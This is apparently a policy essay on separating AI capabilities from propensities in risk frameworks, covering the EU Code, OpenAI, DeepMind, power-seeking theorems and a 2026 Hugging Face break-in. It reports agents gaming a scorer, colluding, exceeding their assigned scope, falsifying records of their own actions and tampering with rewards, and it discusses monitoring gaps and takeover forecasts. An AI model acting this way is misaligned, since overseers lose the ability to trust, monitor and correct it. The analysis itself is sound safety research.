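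If the developer of Model B, which tried and failed to break into a server, had signed the Code, it would have to describe the model's propensities in a report to the EU's AI Office. It could list the attempt there under lawlessness or misalignment with human intent. But if the developer had defined its cyber offence tiers by hacking skill alone, the attempt would not move Model B into a higher tier.

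The attempt could still affect whether the developer judges a risk acceptable, because that decision must take into account what the developer has learnt from identifying and analysing the risk. The Code also gives a material change in a model's capabilities "and/or propensities" as an example of a reason to reassess the developer's whole safety framework. Model B's behaviour might therefore lead to a review, although no tier would require safeguards because of it.

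The Code also requires less evidence about propensities than about capabilities. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference. To show this, it must run benchmarks and find that the new model scores no higher than the old one, apart from small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. For propensities, the developer only has to be unaware of any difference that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk, so it could meet this condition without ever looking for power-seeking.

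The Code does not make it entirely clear when developers have to test propensities. It requires them to assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", using methods appropriate to the risk. A developer might reasonably test only capabilities for bioweapons risk, where the user supplies the intention, but would find that hard to justify for loss of control.

The rules on elicitation apply to tests of both capabilities and propensities. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous behaviour as the malicious users they are worried about, which makes sense for capabilities. They must also match the tools and software people will probably use with the model, which is just as important for propensities. But the glossary defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. This definition fits propensities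 badly, because an evaluator who strengthens a model's tendency to seek power is no longer measuring the original tendency.

### Other ways of keeping the lists apart

AIRE's lists, as Azarm and colleagues report them, cover only loss of control. The capabilities are agency, deception, situational awareness, autonomous replication and adaptation, and AI research and development. The propensities are power-seeking, specification gaming (another name for reward hacking), deceptive alignment, multi-agent dynamics and lawlessness. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' aims while keeping different ones. This is a particular use of the skill of deception, so deception appears in both lists.

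This division is sensible, but a single experiment can produce evidence for both entries. Azarm and colleagues describe work by Panfilov and colleagues, who asked models to help with harmful requests and found that some gave convincing but fake answers. Larger and more capable models produced more convincing fakes. Azarm and colleagues suggest that the result belongs under both deception and deceptive alignment, because giving a fake answer without being asked to is a tendency, while making it convincing takes skill.

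"Multi-agent dynamics" is a less successful entry because it refers to what happens when several systems interact, which may depend as much on how people connect them as on any one model's inclinations. The EU's drafters named more specific behaviours, collusion and conflict.

The MIT AI Risk Repository also has separate headings, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". But its description of the first heading includes AI systems that use deception, manipulation or situational awareness to gain power. A reader could count the entries under each heading to see how often authors raised each kind of concern, but could not treat the two concerns as independent.

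Researchers can also set aside both capabilities and propensities. According to Uuk and colleagues, Stix and colleagues judged in 2025 that too little was known about how these properties contribute to loss of control, so they analysed permissions, affordances and the deployment context instead. This is practical because a company can check which servers an agent may reach without knowing anything about its goals. But the company can't use this approach to work out which agents need tight restrictions.

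### Eight unlike properties on one scale

Uuk and colleagues drew eight properties from published accounts of how people might lose control of AI: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. They concentrated on capabilities because they wanted to know whether near-future models will have dangerous ones, leaving aside whether guardrails could restrain them, and because they found little research on propensities.

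Several of their definitions nonetheless describe propensities. They define self-preservation as a model attempting to resist shutdown, and reward hacking as exploiting a reward that does not match what the designer intended. A model that could do these things but never did would fit neither definition.

They selected 19 studies, covering models available up to mid-2025. Some studies bore on more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to assess. Three of the authors independently rated each pair on three kinds of validity:

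- construct validity, or whether the test really measures the intended property;
- content validity, or whether it covers all the important aspects of that property;
- external validity, or whether the findings hold in other settings, especially real use.

Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority view generally prevailed. Any "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence speculative. A study with mostly "caution" ratings made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether its findings supported the property or counted against it. A study with at least two "reasonable" ratings and none "insufficient" made it highly plausible or highly implausible. The final verdict on each property combined the results of its studies.

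Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. They rated autonomous replication speculative, because its two studies pointed in opposite directions, and situational awareness weakly implausible. They summarise the evidence for loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible", meaning that there is supporting evidence with significant limitations. They stress that they are not estimating a probability.

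Using one scale for all eight properties makes this verdict hard to interpret, because capabilities and propensities require different evidence. If a model does something once, and not by luck, that is strong evidence that it can. Showing a propensity requires knowing how often the model does it and in what range of situations.

One of the studies, by Denison and colleagues (2024), illustrates the difference. They trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases in the new environments, and further training against gaming did not eliminate it. The result is strong evidence that these models could tamper with their rewards, but weak evidence that models with ordinary training tend to. Uuk and colleagues recognise this. They write that the studies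 already show models can behave this way and that the main uncertainty is whether they would under natural conditions, yet they give reward hacking a single verdict of "weakly plausible".

Explicit instructions cause a similar problem. Uuk and colleagues, analysing how stricter raters might score the studies, suggest lowering the construct validity rating when a behaviour appears only after researchers have told the model, for instance, that it wants to preserve itself. That is reasonable for self-preservation, because the researchers may have created the tendency. But telling a model to persuade someone is a normal way to test how persuasive it can be, so a lower rating would not mean the same thing there.

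Five of the 25 pairs counted against a property. All five came from tests of what models could do, covering replication, situational awareness and stealth, and none concerned self-preservation, reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. The evidence for bad tendencies isn't necessarily stronger, because a model can plainly fail a test of ability, whereas researchers who don't observe a bad tendency may not have found the situation that brings it out. Uuk and colleagues also preferred influential studies, and they point out that null results attract less attention.

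Evidence that models lack an ability also goes out of date faster. The verdict on situational awareness is based mainly on a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed a demanding set of tests. It was the only study in the review to receive a "highly" verdict in either direction. A more capable model might pass the same tests, so the result is weak evidence about models released since. Uuk and colleagues warn that weak plausibility at one level of capability does not limit plausibility at higher levels.

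The evidence for goal misgeneralisation came from only one study, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on a narrow task and found that the models became misaligned much more broadly. Uuk and colleagues doubt that this was goal misgeneralisation, since the behaviour might have been random or inconsistent, and they say the definition seems to combine several distinct kinds of failure. They still rate the property weakly plausible, as they do persuasion, which is much easier to define and test.

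The raters' disagreements are weak evidence that mixed terms, which combine a skill with an inclination to use it, are harder to judge. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.24, partly because nearly four-fifths of all ratings were "caution". A measure better suited to such lopsided ratings gave 0.67. One rater chose "reasonable" and another "insufficient" in only two cases, one for a study of strategic deception and the other for a study of reward hacking. Both disagreements were about construct validity, or whether the test measured the right thing. Strategic deception and reward hacking are both mixed terms, which may explain the disagreements, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

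The overall ratings depend on how strict the raters are. Uuk and colleagues found that with stricter scoring, five more properties would be rated speculative, as autonomous replication already is. With more generous scoring, agency and strategic deception could be rated highly plausible.

A common scale is still useful for comparing the quality of studies, since we can judge any experiment by whether it resembles real use (its external validity). None of the 19 studies received a "reasonable" rating on this measure, and Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never achieve one for the most dangerous properties. They also avoid calculating an overall risk from the eight verdicts, because nobody has validated a model of how the properties combine. That is wise, since loss of control requires ability and inclination in the same system, and we cannot tell from separate verdicts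 whether any one model had both.

### Capability thresholds at the companies

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds in three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate an attack from start to finish on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

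OpenAI's framework covers goals only indirectly, in research categories that have no thresholds of their own. OpenAI describes all of them as areas of capability, but defines two, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as an "ability and propensity". Another, autonomous replication and adaptation, covers models that can resist shutdown and acquire resources "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". This category would include both a model that does this at a criminal's request and one that does it unprompted.

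Under OpenAI's framework, the required response to a bad propensity depends on the model's capabilities. If a model at the High or Critical level is found to be inclined to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would work despite that inclination. The framework sets no corresponding requirement for models below those levels. Model B would therefore require no response unless it had reached a threshold in another area.

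OpenAI would also have difficulty making a propensity a tracked category. A tracked risk must be plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be measurable, which OpenAI defines as being able to build *capability* evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. Power-seeking might meet the other conditions but fail this one, because a test of what a model can do cannot measure how often it would seek power.

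At the High level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifically requires safeguards against misalignment only for cybersecurity, and only for large-scale use inside the company. In the April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the attention to misalignment in internal use much better than the previous version's single sentence on alignment. But he found the proposed misalignment safeguards inadequate and objected that OpenAI did not say how much assurance they had to provide.

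The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 exposed another weakness. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring is mainly a precaution against what a model may be inclined to do, but OpenAI decided whether to use it based on an estimate of capability, so an error in that estimate left nobody watching for bad behaviour.

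Constantin reports that OpenAI then made a new monitoring system compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. The system checks every fragment of text a model processes, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds about 20% to computing costs. The rule still depends on capability, so if OpenAI underestimates another model's capability, that model could go unmonitored. Monitoring every model would avoid this, but the added cost is an understandable reason to set a cut-off.

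On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the decision to the break-in and the discovery that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early October. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still used the existing thresholds when it named Astra the company's first Critical model. The reason OpenAI gave was purely about capability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

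OpenAI has started to give propensity more attention outside its thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) describes extra controls in training to discourage reward hacking, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also includes alignment tests among the company's precautions for internal deployment. Outsiders cannot tell from either change what test result would stop a model from being used, which is what a threshold is meant to specify.

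Google DeepMind deals with goals by looking for an ability that would make bad goals dangerous. In February 2025, it added levels to its Frontier Safety Framework for "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would achieve a goal. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

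This applies the 2023 heuristic of Shevlane and colleagues to misalignment. As long as a model lacks the skill to pursue bad goals undetected, the company doesn't need to know what its goals are. Phuong and colleagues built their tests of stealth and situational awareness to check for that skill. Once a model passes such tests, they cannot show whether it would undermine control or merely could, and the company has to rely on safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

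Anthropic has moved away from relying on fixed thresholds. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, is built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Unlike a capability threshold, a report on overall risk can include evidence about a model's inclinations. It also leaves more to the company's judgement, so outsiders may find it harder to tell when the company has broken its own policy.

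### A release stopped because of a propensity

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a decision about propensity, because it was based on how the model used its abilities when it was supposed to keep to a limit.

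None of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework mentions whether a model stays within its authorised scope. The framework supports the decision most directly through capability. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking as Astra, it was at the Critical level, so OpenAI could not release it without adequate safeguards. A tendency to exceed its scope would make it harder to show that those safeguards were adequate, particularly if the model also tended to undermine them. OpenAI's leaders can also reject a release on the advice of the company's internal safety group, so they may not have needed a specific rule.

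On this reading, the framework supported the decision only because the model was so capable. If a model below the High level had acted outside its authorised scope just as often, OpenAI could have released it without crossing any of the framework's written thresholds.

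## Arguments for separating them and for combining them

A company that bases its safeguards on capability alone has accepted at least some of the arguments for separating capability from propensity. Supporters of separation argue that the two vary independently, that they need different remedies, and that a model without a dangerous capability is safe whatever its propensities. Supporters of combining them reply that an AI needs both to do harm on its own, that capable systems acquire reasons to seek power, and that we cannot describe some capabilities without mentioning a goal. Much of the disagreement arises because people treat a good argument about the concepts as if it also settled how to measure them or how to make release decisions.

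### Skill and motive can vary independently

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known defence of this claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and by a final goal he means something an agent values for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent system might have counting the grains of sand on one island as its only final goal.

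Applied to a list of AI dangers, the argument goes:

1. A search for effective plans can serve any final goal.
2. An agent's skill at planning therefore leaves its final goal open, so we cannot infer one from the other.
3. A list with a single entry for both will lump together systems that differ in an important way.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Propensities can likewise depend on capabilities. A model cannot tend to mislead its monitors until it can recognise that it is being monitored, so weak models will lack some bad tendencies simply because they are weak.

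One objection comes from moral philosophy. The forum post *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. Bostrom answers that an agent could plan very well while lacking whatever faculty lets people understand moral facts. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. We may call this man irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

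A more practical objection is that the thesis concerns all logically possible agents, and developers do not pick from these at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks it is fair to suspect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that language models with a good grasp of morality are less likely to pursue a badly worded goal to absurd lengths. If he is right, ability and good behaviour may tend to increase together, although some tests have found more misaligned motives in models trained to reason.

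Capability and propensity would be different properties even if they were strongly correlated, so the orthogonality argument is right that they are conceptually distinct. It does not settle whether a test can isolate either one, or whether someone approving a release should weigh them separately.

### An ability and a tendency need different remedies

A developer needs to know whether a risk comes from a model's abilities or its tendencies, because the remedies differ. A single score for both will not show which it is. The developer can respond to a dangerous ability by restricting who uses the model and which tools it can reach, and to a dangerous tendency by retraining the model or changing the training that rewarded the behaviour. The wrong remedy may achieve very little. For example, screening customers will not stop a model that breaks into servers without being told to, and training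 a model to refuse will not stop a thief who steals its parameters and fine-tunes the refusals away.

This argument is weaker where the remedies overlap. Cutting off a model's internet access limits what it can do, whether it is following a criminal's instructions or acting unasked. Removing dangerous material from its training data may take away an ability that would be unsafe even in a well-intentioned model. A company that plans to isolate its models in either case might reasonably question paying for tests to tell the two apart.

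The diagnosis matters because a developer who leaves a tendency to break out in place will need stronger isolation for each more capable version of the model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address its causes. An incident log that recorded only "break-in" would give investigators little help with these questions.

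This argument applies mainly to deciding what to fix. Someone deciding whether to release a model could still use a combined rating, as long as the engineers fixing it can see the separate results behind the rating.

### Inability makes trust unnecessary

Some developers and regulators are borrowing the safety case from other dangerous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives a standard definition of it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry introduced it formally in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects the first ones for advanced AI to rely on inability arguments, which have roughly this form:

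1. To cause a certain kind of harm, a model would need capabilities above a certain threshold.
2. Tests with adequate elicitation show that this model is below the threshold.
3. The model therefore cannot cause that harm, whatever it is inclined to do.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops an argument of this kind for cyber attacks. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require trusting the model to behave well once it is in use.

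An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill, only works if evaluators measure capability separately from propensity. If a combined score counted unprompted break-ins, a highly skilled model that rarely attempted them could score as low as an unskilled one. Evaluators can show that a model lacks the skill only by instructing it to attempt a break-in, and even then the result depends on whether the model cooperates.

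The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability fails once the model acquires that ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that inability is unlikely to remain the main basis of safety cases. As systems cross capability thresholds, developers will instead have to argue that the capabilities will not be used to cause unacceptable harm. OpenAI reached that point in cybersecurity in September 2026, when it placed Astra at the Critical level. It could no longer argue that the model lacked hacking skill, so it had to rely on safeguards around the model or on evidence about how the model behaves.

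A supporter of separation can accept all of this, since the argument applies only while a model lacks the ability. But its failure once the model gains the ability does count against frameworks that separate the two properties and then measure only one. A developer that has never studied its models' propensities will have the least evidence about them when it needs that evidence most urgently, just after the inability argument fails. The argument is therefore a good reason to measure capability separately, but it supports letting capability alone settle a decision only while the ability is absent.

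### An AI acting on its own needs both

One argument for combining capabilities and propensities is that loss of control requires both, along with opportunity, in the same system. If one team tests capabilities and another tests propensities, each will compare its results with its own threshold. A dangerous model could pass both comparisons because nobody is responsible for considering the results together.

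Separate averages for propensity and capability can hide differences between kinds of job. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are impossible to complete. The agent attempts a break-in on 20% of the impossible jobs and none of the possible ones, so a propensity test covering both kinds finds a rate of 10%. When evaluators tell it to break in, it succeeds in 30% of attempts, averaged over the targets within reach on both kinds of job. Multiplying the two averages suggests that it will break in on 3% of jobs.

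The real figure depends on where the easy targets are. If an agent succeeds against 50% of the targets within reach on impossible jobs and 10% of those on possible jobs, it will break in on 5% of all jobs. A second agent with those percentages reversed will break in on 1%. Both agents would have the same two averages, but the first would break in five times as often.

Separate lists can still be combined at the end. Shevlane and colleagues kept two lists but advised developers not to train models whose capabilities and misalignment would together be enough for extreme harm. However, organisations tend to neglect work that nobody is responsible for, and combining the lists could become such work. OpenAI's framework, for example, does not require anyone to assess how close a model below its thresholds is to being dangerous if the model tends to undermine safeguards.

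That is a good argument for judging capability and propensity together, but people sometimes take it as an argument for merging them into one category, which would make the problem worse. A single break-in rate would hide how often the agent tries, how often it succeeds and in which situations it does either. A company can make one person responsible for the combined risk while still recording capability and propensity separately.

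### Whether ability predicts power-seeking

Bostrom also made an argument that counts against separation. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, would help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only final goals. Two agents with completely different final goals might both want more computing power to achieve them.

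The argument for combining then runs:

1. Power helps an agent to achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. The more capable an agent is, the more likely it is to notice this and act on it.
3. Capable agents will therefore tend to seek power, whatever their final goals.
4. A taxonomy should therefore treat power-seeking as something that comes with capability.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical result in this area. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states and a finite number of actions that move an agent between them. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. V*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and always makes the best choice. The power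 of a state is, roughly, the average of V* over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

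The theorem about shutdown uses symmetry. In a simple example, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state for good, or avoid it and settle in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so avoiding it is the best choice in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which "most" reward functions means most of the ways to rearrange any given function's rewards among the states.

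The result applies to agents that behave optimally in finite worlds. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to trained systems, but they did not prove it. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some arrangements more likely than others. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, and say they do not yet understand when a power-seeking agent would tend to disempower others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality and extends the result to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, in which changing which outcomes score highly changes what the procedure chooses.

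#### What changes when training shapes the goal

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the objection that trained agents do not acquire goals at random. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, if an agent is trained on a video game in which a coin is always at the end of the level, it might learn to reach the coin or to reach the end. Both goals are in the set because both would produce the same behaviour in training.

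They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else, and prove that most goals in the set lead it to avoid shutdown. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that shutdown is the best choice under some goal in the set. The agent visits the shutdown state once, but it could instead have visited some other state repeatedly. If it gives enough weight to later rewards, those repeated visits count for more than one visit. Shutdown must therefore have the higher reward, or the agent would have chosen the other state.
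2. Swap the rewards of the two states. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so shutdown is no longer the best choice.
3. Neither state appeared in training, so the swap changes nothing about how the agent would have behaved there. The new goal is also in the training-compatible set.
4. If there are n states that the agent could revisit in this way, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead to avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90%.

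Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this. The agent learns a goal drawn at random from those compatible with its training. The numbers of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, and the agent gives high weight to future rewards. From the new situation, the agent cannot reach any state it saw in training.

The proof's conclusion depends mostly on the random choice of goal and the complete break with training. Under these assumptions, nothing in training affects how the agent values any state it can now reach, even if a developer had trained it to accept shutdown in a thousand similar situations. Neural networks usually carry some behaviour over to similar cases, so their goals are unlikely to be random in this way. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that developers who aim to train systems not to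 seek power will find it fairly easy, since evolution had no such aim. He still expects that, by default, incentives to seek power will show in the behaviour of strategic agents with problematic objectives.

#### From useful to pursued

Gallow objects to the step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will pursue power". He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. When people say that a system "will be incentivised" to gain power, they may mean only that having power would help it, which is easy to show, or that pursuing power would be rational, which is what the argument needs. Replying that a superintelligent system could gain power with few drawbacks does not answer the objection, because it assumes something about what the system does and doesn't want.

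Gallow then uses decision theory to test the thesis for an agent whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. He does not find that it is more likely than not to favour survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The bias towards keeping its desires is open to dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

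Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, and proves that several versions of power are useful for agents with random goals. Survival is an example, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, but it also has other options.

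But he also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two kinds of power. One lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one does better by ruling that one out, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes, compared with a 5/6 chance under the other power. An agent that wants only one outcome does better by raising that outcome's chance, since it gets 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which kind of power it will seek.

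The exception is absolute power, or something close to it, which would appeal to almost any agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more predictive for systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting what systems do in a world like the present one, where many parties compete and seeking power is risky.

Thorstad argues that a case for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power strongly enough to disempower humanity for it, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems do so. Among humans, many would like more money, fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, partly because most of us find that prospect unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this general point and compare AI systems to states that seek power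 without obliterating every competitor. Thorstad's own positive evidence is weaker. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it answered no, but that tells us little about what it would do with a real opportunity.

Saying that capability predicts power-seeking means treating them as two properties that tend to occur together. If the prediction were reliable, one test could cover both, but the theorems are far from showing that it is. They describe what would benefit an agent with a randomly chosen goal. They do give developers a reason to test for power-seeking more thoroughly as models improve, particularly if a model might one day have a realistic chance of taking control.

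### Autonomy needs a goal

Autonomy is the hardest ability to describe without mentioning goals, because keeping a plan going despite setbacks is a skill only in relation to some outcome. To test whether an agent can run an online shop for a week, an evaluator has to give it a goal. Without one, the evaluator couldn't say whether a late delivery was an obstacle or whether the agent had handled it well. On this view, a list of capabilities that includes autonomy already includes goals.

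The argument is flawed because an agent can need a goal without having one of its own. In the usual language agent Tarsney describes, the user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in. Similarly, a taxi driver needs a destination to show how well she can drive, but the trip doesn't show where she would go on her day off. An evaluator can therefore record as a capability how well an agent pursues an assigned goal, and record as a propensity whether it pursues goals that nobody assigned.

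That reply works for the choice of goal, but less well for persistence. An agent that tries a tenth approach after nine failures will finish more jobs than one that gives up, so persistence adds to its measured ability. Persistence is also a propensity, and it is dangerous if the tenth approach is to cheat. OpenAI described one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in as a "highly-persistent internal model". Developers have good commercial reasons to want persistence, and they may be unable to reduce it without making the model less capable.

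This conceptual argument shows that some terms mix capability and propensity, but not that all terms do. A taxonomy can still list persistence under both headings, with one test of whether the agent overcomes obstacles and another of whether it stops when the only way forward is forbidden.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The break-in of July 2026 happened during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

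They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered an unsanctioned way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. According to Greenblatt's summary, also called *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it.

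METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. The agents joined in although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

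These conclusions are limited because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, their data did not cover all the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Still, they had access to over a thousand full transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

A capability-only scheme could have flagged the skill, but only with an accurate estimate and tests of groups of agents. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company underestimated the model that escaped, and METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. An inability argument based on tests of single agents would therefore have been wrong even if every test had been accurate. The harm also came from a capability test, so a developer that regarded such tests as harmless measurement would have had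 no reason to guard against the agents being tested.

A propensity-only scheme could have drawn on earlier behaviour. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives the personal view of Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators. She writes that six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved a single agent that edited its tests or opened a file of answers. Someone who took that tendency seriously might have predicted that agents given impossible tasks would try to cheat the scorer. But they would have had no idea how much damage the agents could do, and might have expected more edited test files. A propensity test with only solvable tasks, or only one agent at a time, could also have missed most of what happened.

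The incident shows how much a propensity depends on the range of situations stated for it. Nearly 60% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but probably no more than a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched did. The higher figure is more useful for predicting what agents will do once they can organise, and the lower one is more useful for estimating how often a run like this leads to trouble, so a report that gave only one of them would be misleading.

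How well a bundled scheme would have worked depends on how its designers scored it. If they had counted unprompted attacks on outside companies, a model that had hacked only on instruction and cheated only in small ways would have scored zero. They might have predicted such an attack by estimating its risk from the model's hacking skill and its habit of cheating, but they would have needed to measure each separately. It would have been worth asking beforehand what agents this good at hacking would do if they treated the scorer of a hacking test as earlier agents had treated their test files, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

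The agents' behaviour is also evidence about whether capable systems seek power. To get a passing score, they gained access that their task did not call for, which is the kind of behaviour Bostrom's thesis predicts. One case cannot show that most goals would lead to such behaviour, particularly because the impossible tasks gave these agents an unusual incentive. But the case weakens Thorstad's hope that better understanding will keep models within bounds, since these agents recognised the limits of their assignment and exceeded them.

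Cotra's assessment combines propensity and capability but judges each separately. The "propensity dimensions" she lists are scale, cooperation between agents, the ambition and time horizon of their misaligned goals, and deceptiveness. She argues that another jump of the same size along these dimensions could motivate agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. On capability, she forecasts that leading agents will probably be able to do this within six months. Her conclusion that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover depends on both forecasts, but a reader can reject one without rejecting the other.

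The number of agents that joined in is an odd entry on her list. It partly reflects their willingness to cooperate, but it also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched at once and whether they could reach one another. Those are affordances, which OpenAI could change without retraining a model.

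## How tests of ability and tests of tendency are designed

One experiment can rarely test both what a model can do and what it tends to do, because evaluators have to take away the model's choice about whether to do something when they test ability and leave that choice open when they test tendency.

### Instructing a model or leaving it a choice

Suppose a company wants to know whether its agent might break into other firms' servers. To test capability, evaluators set up a practice server and tell the agent to fetch a hidden file from it. They give it the tools a serious attacker would have. They also prevent refusals, perhaps by using a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. If the agent fails, they improve the prompt, add tools or let it try again. They then report the best performance and how many attempts it took.

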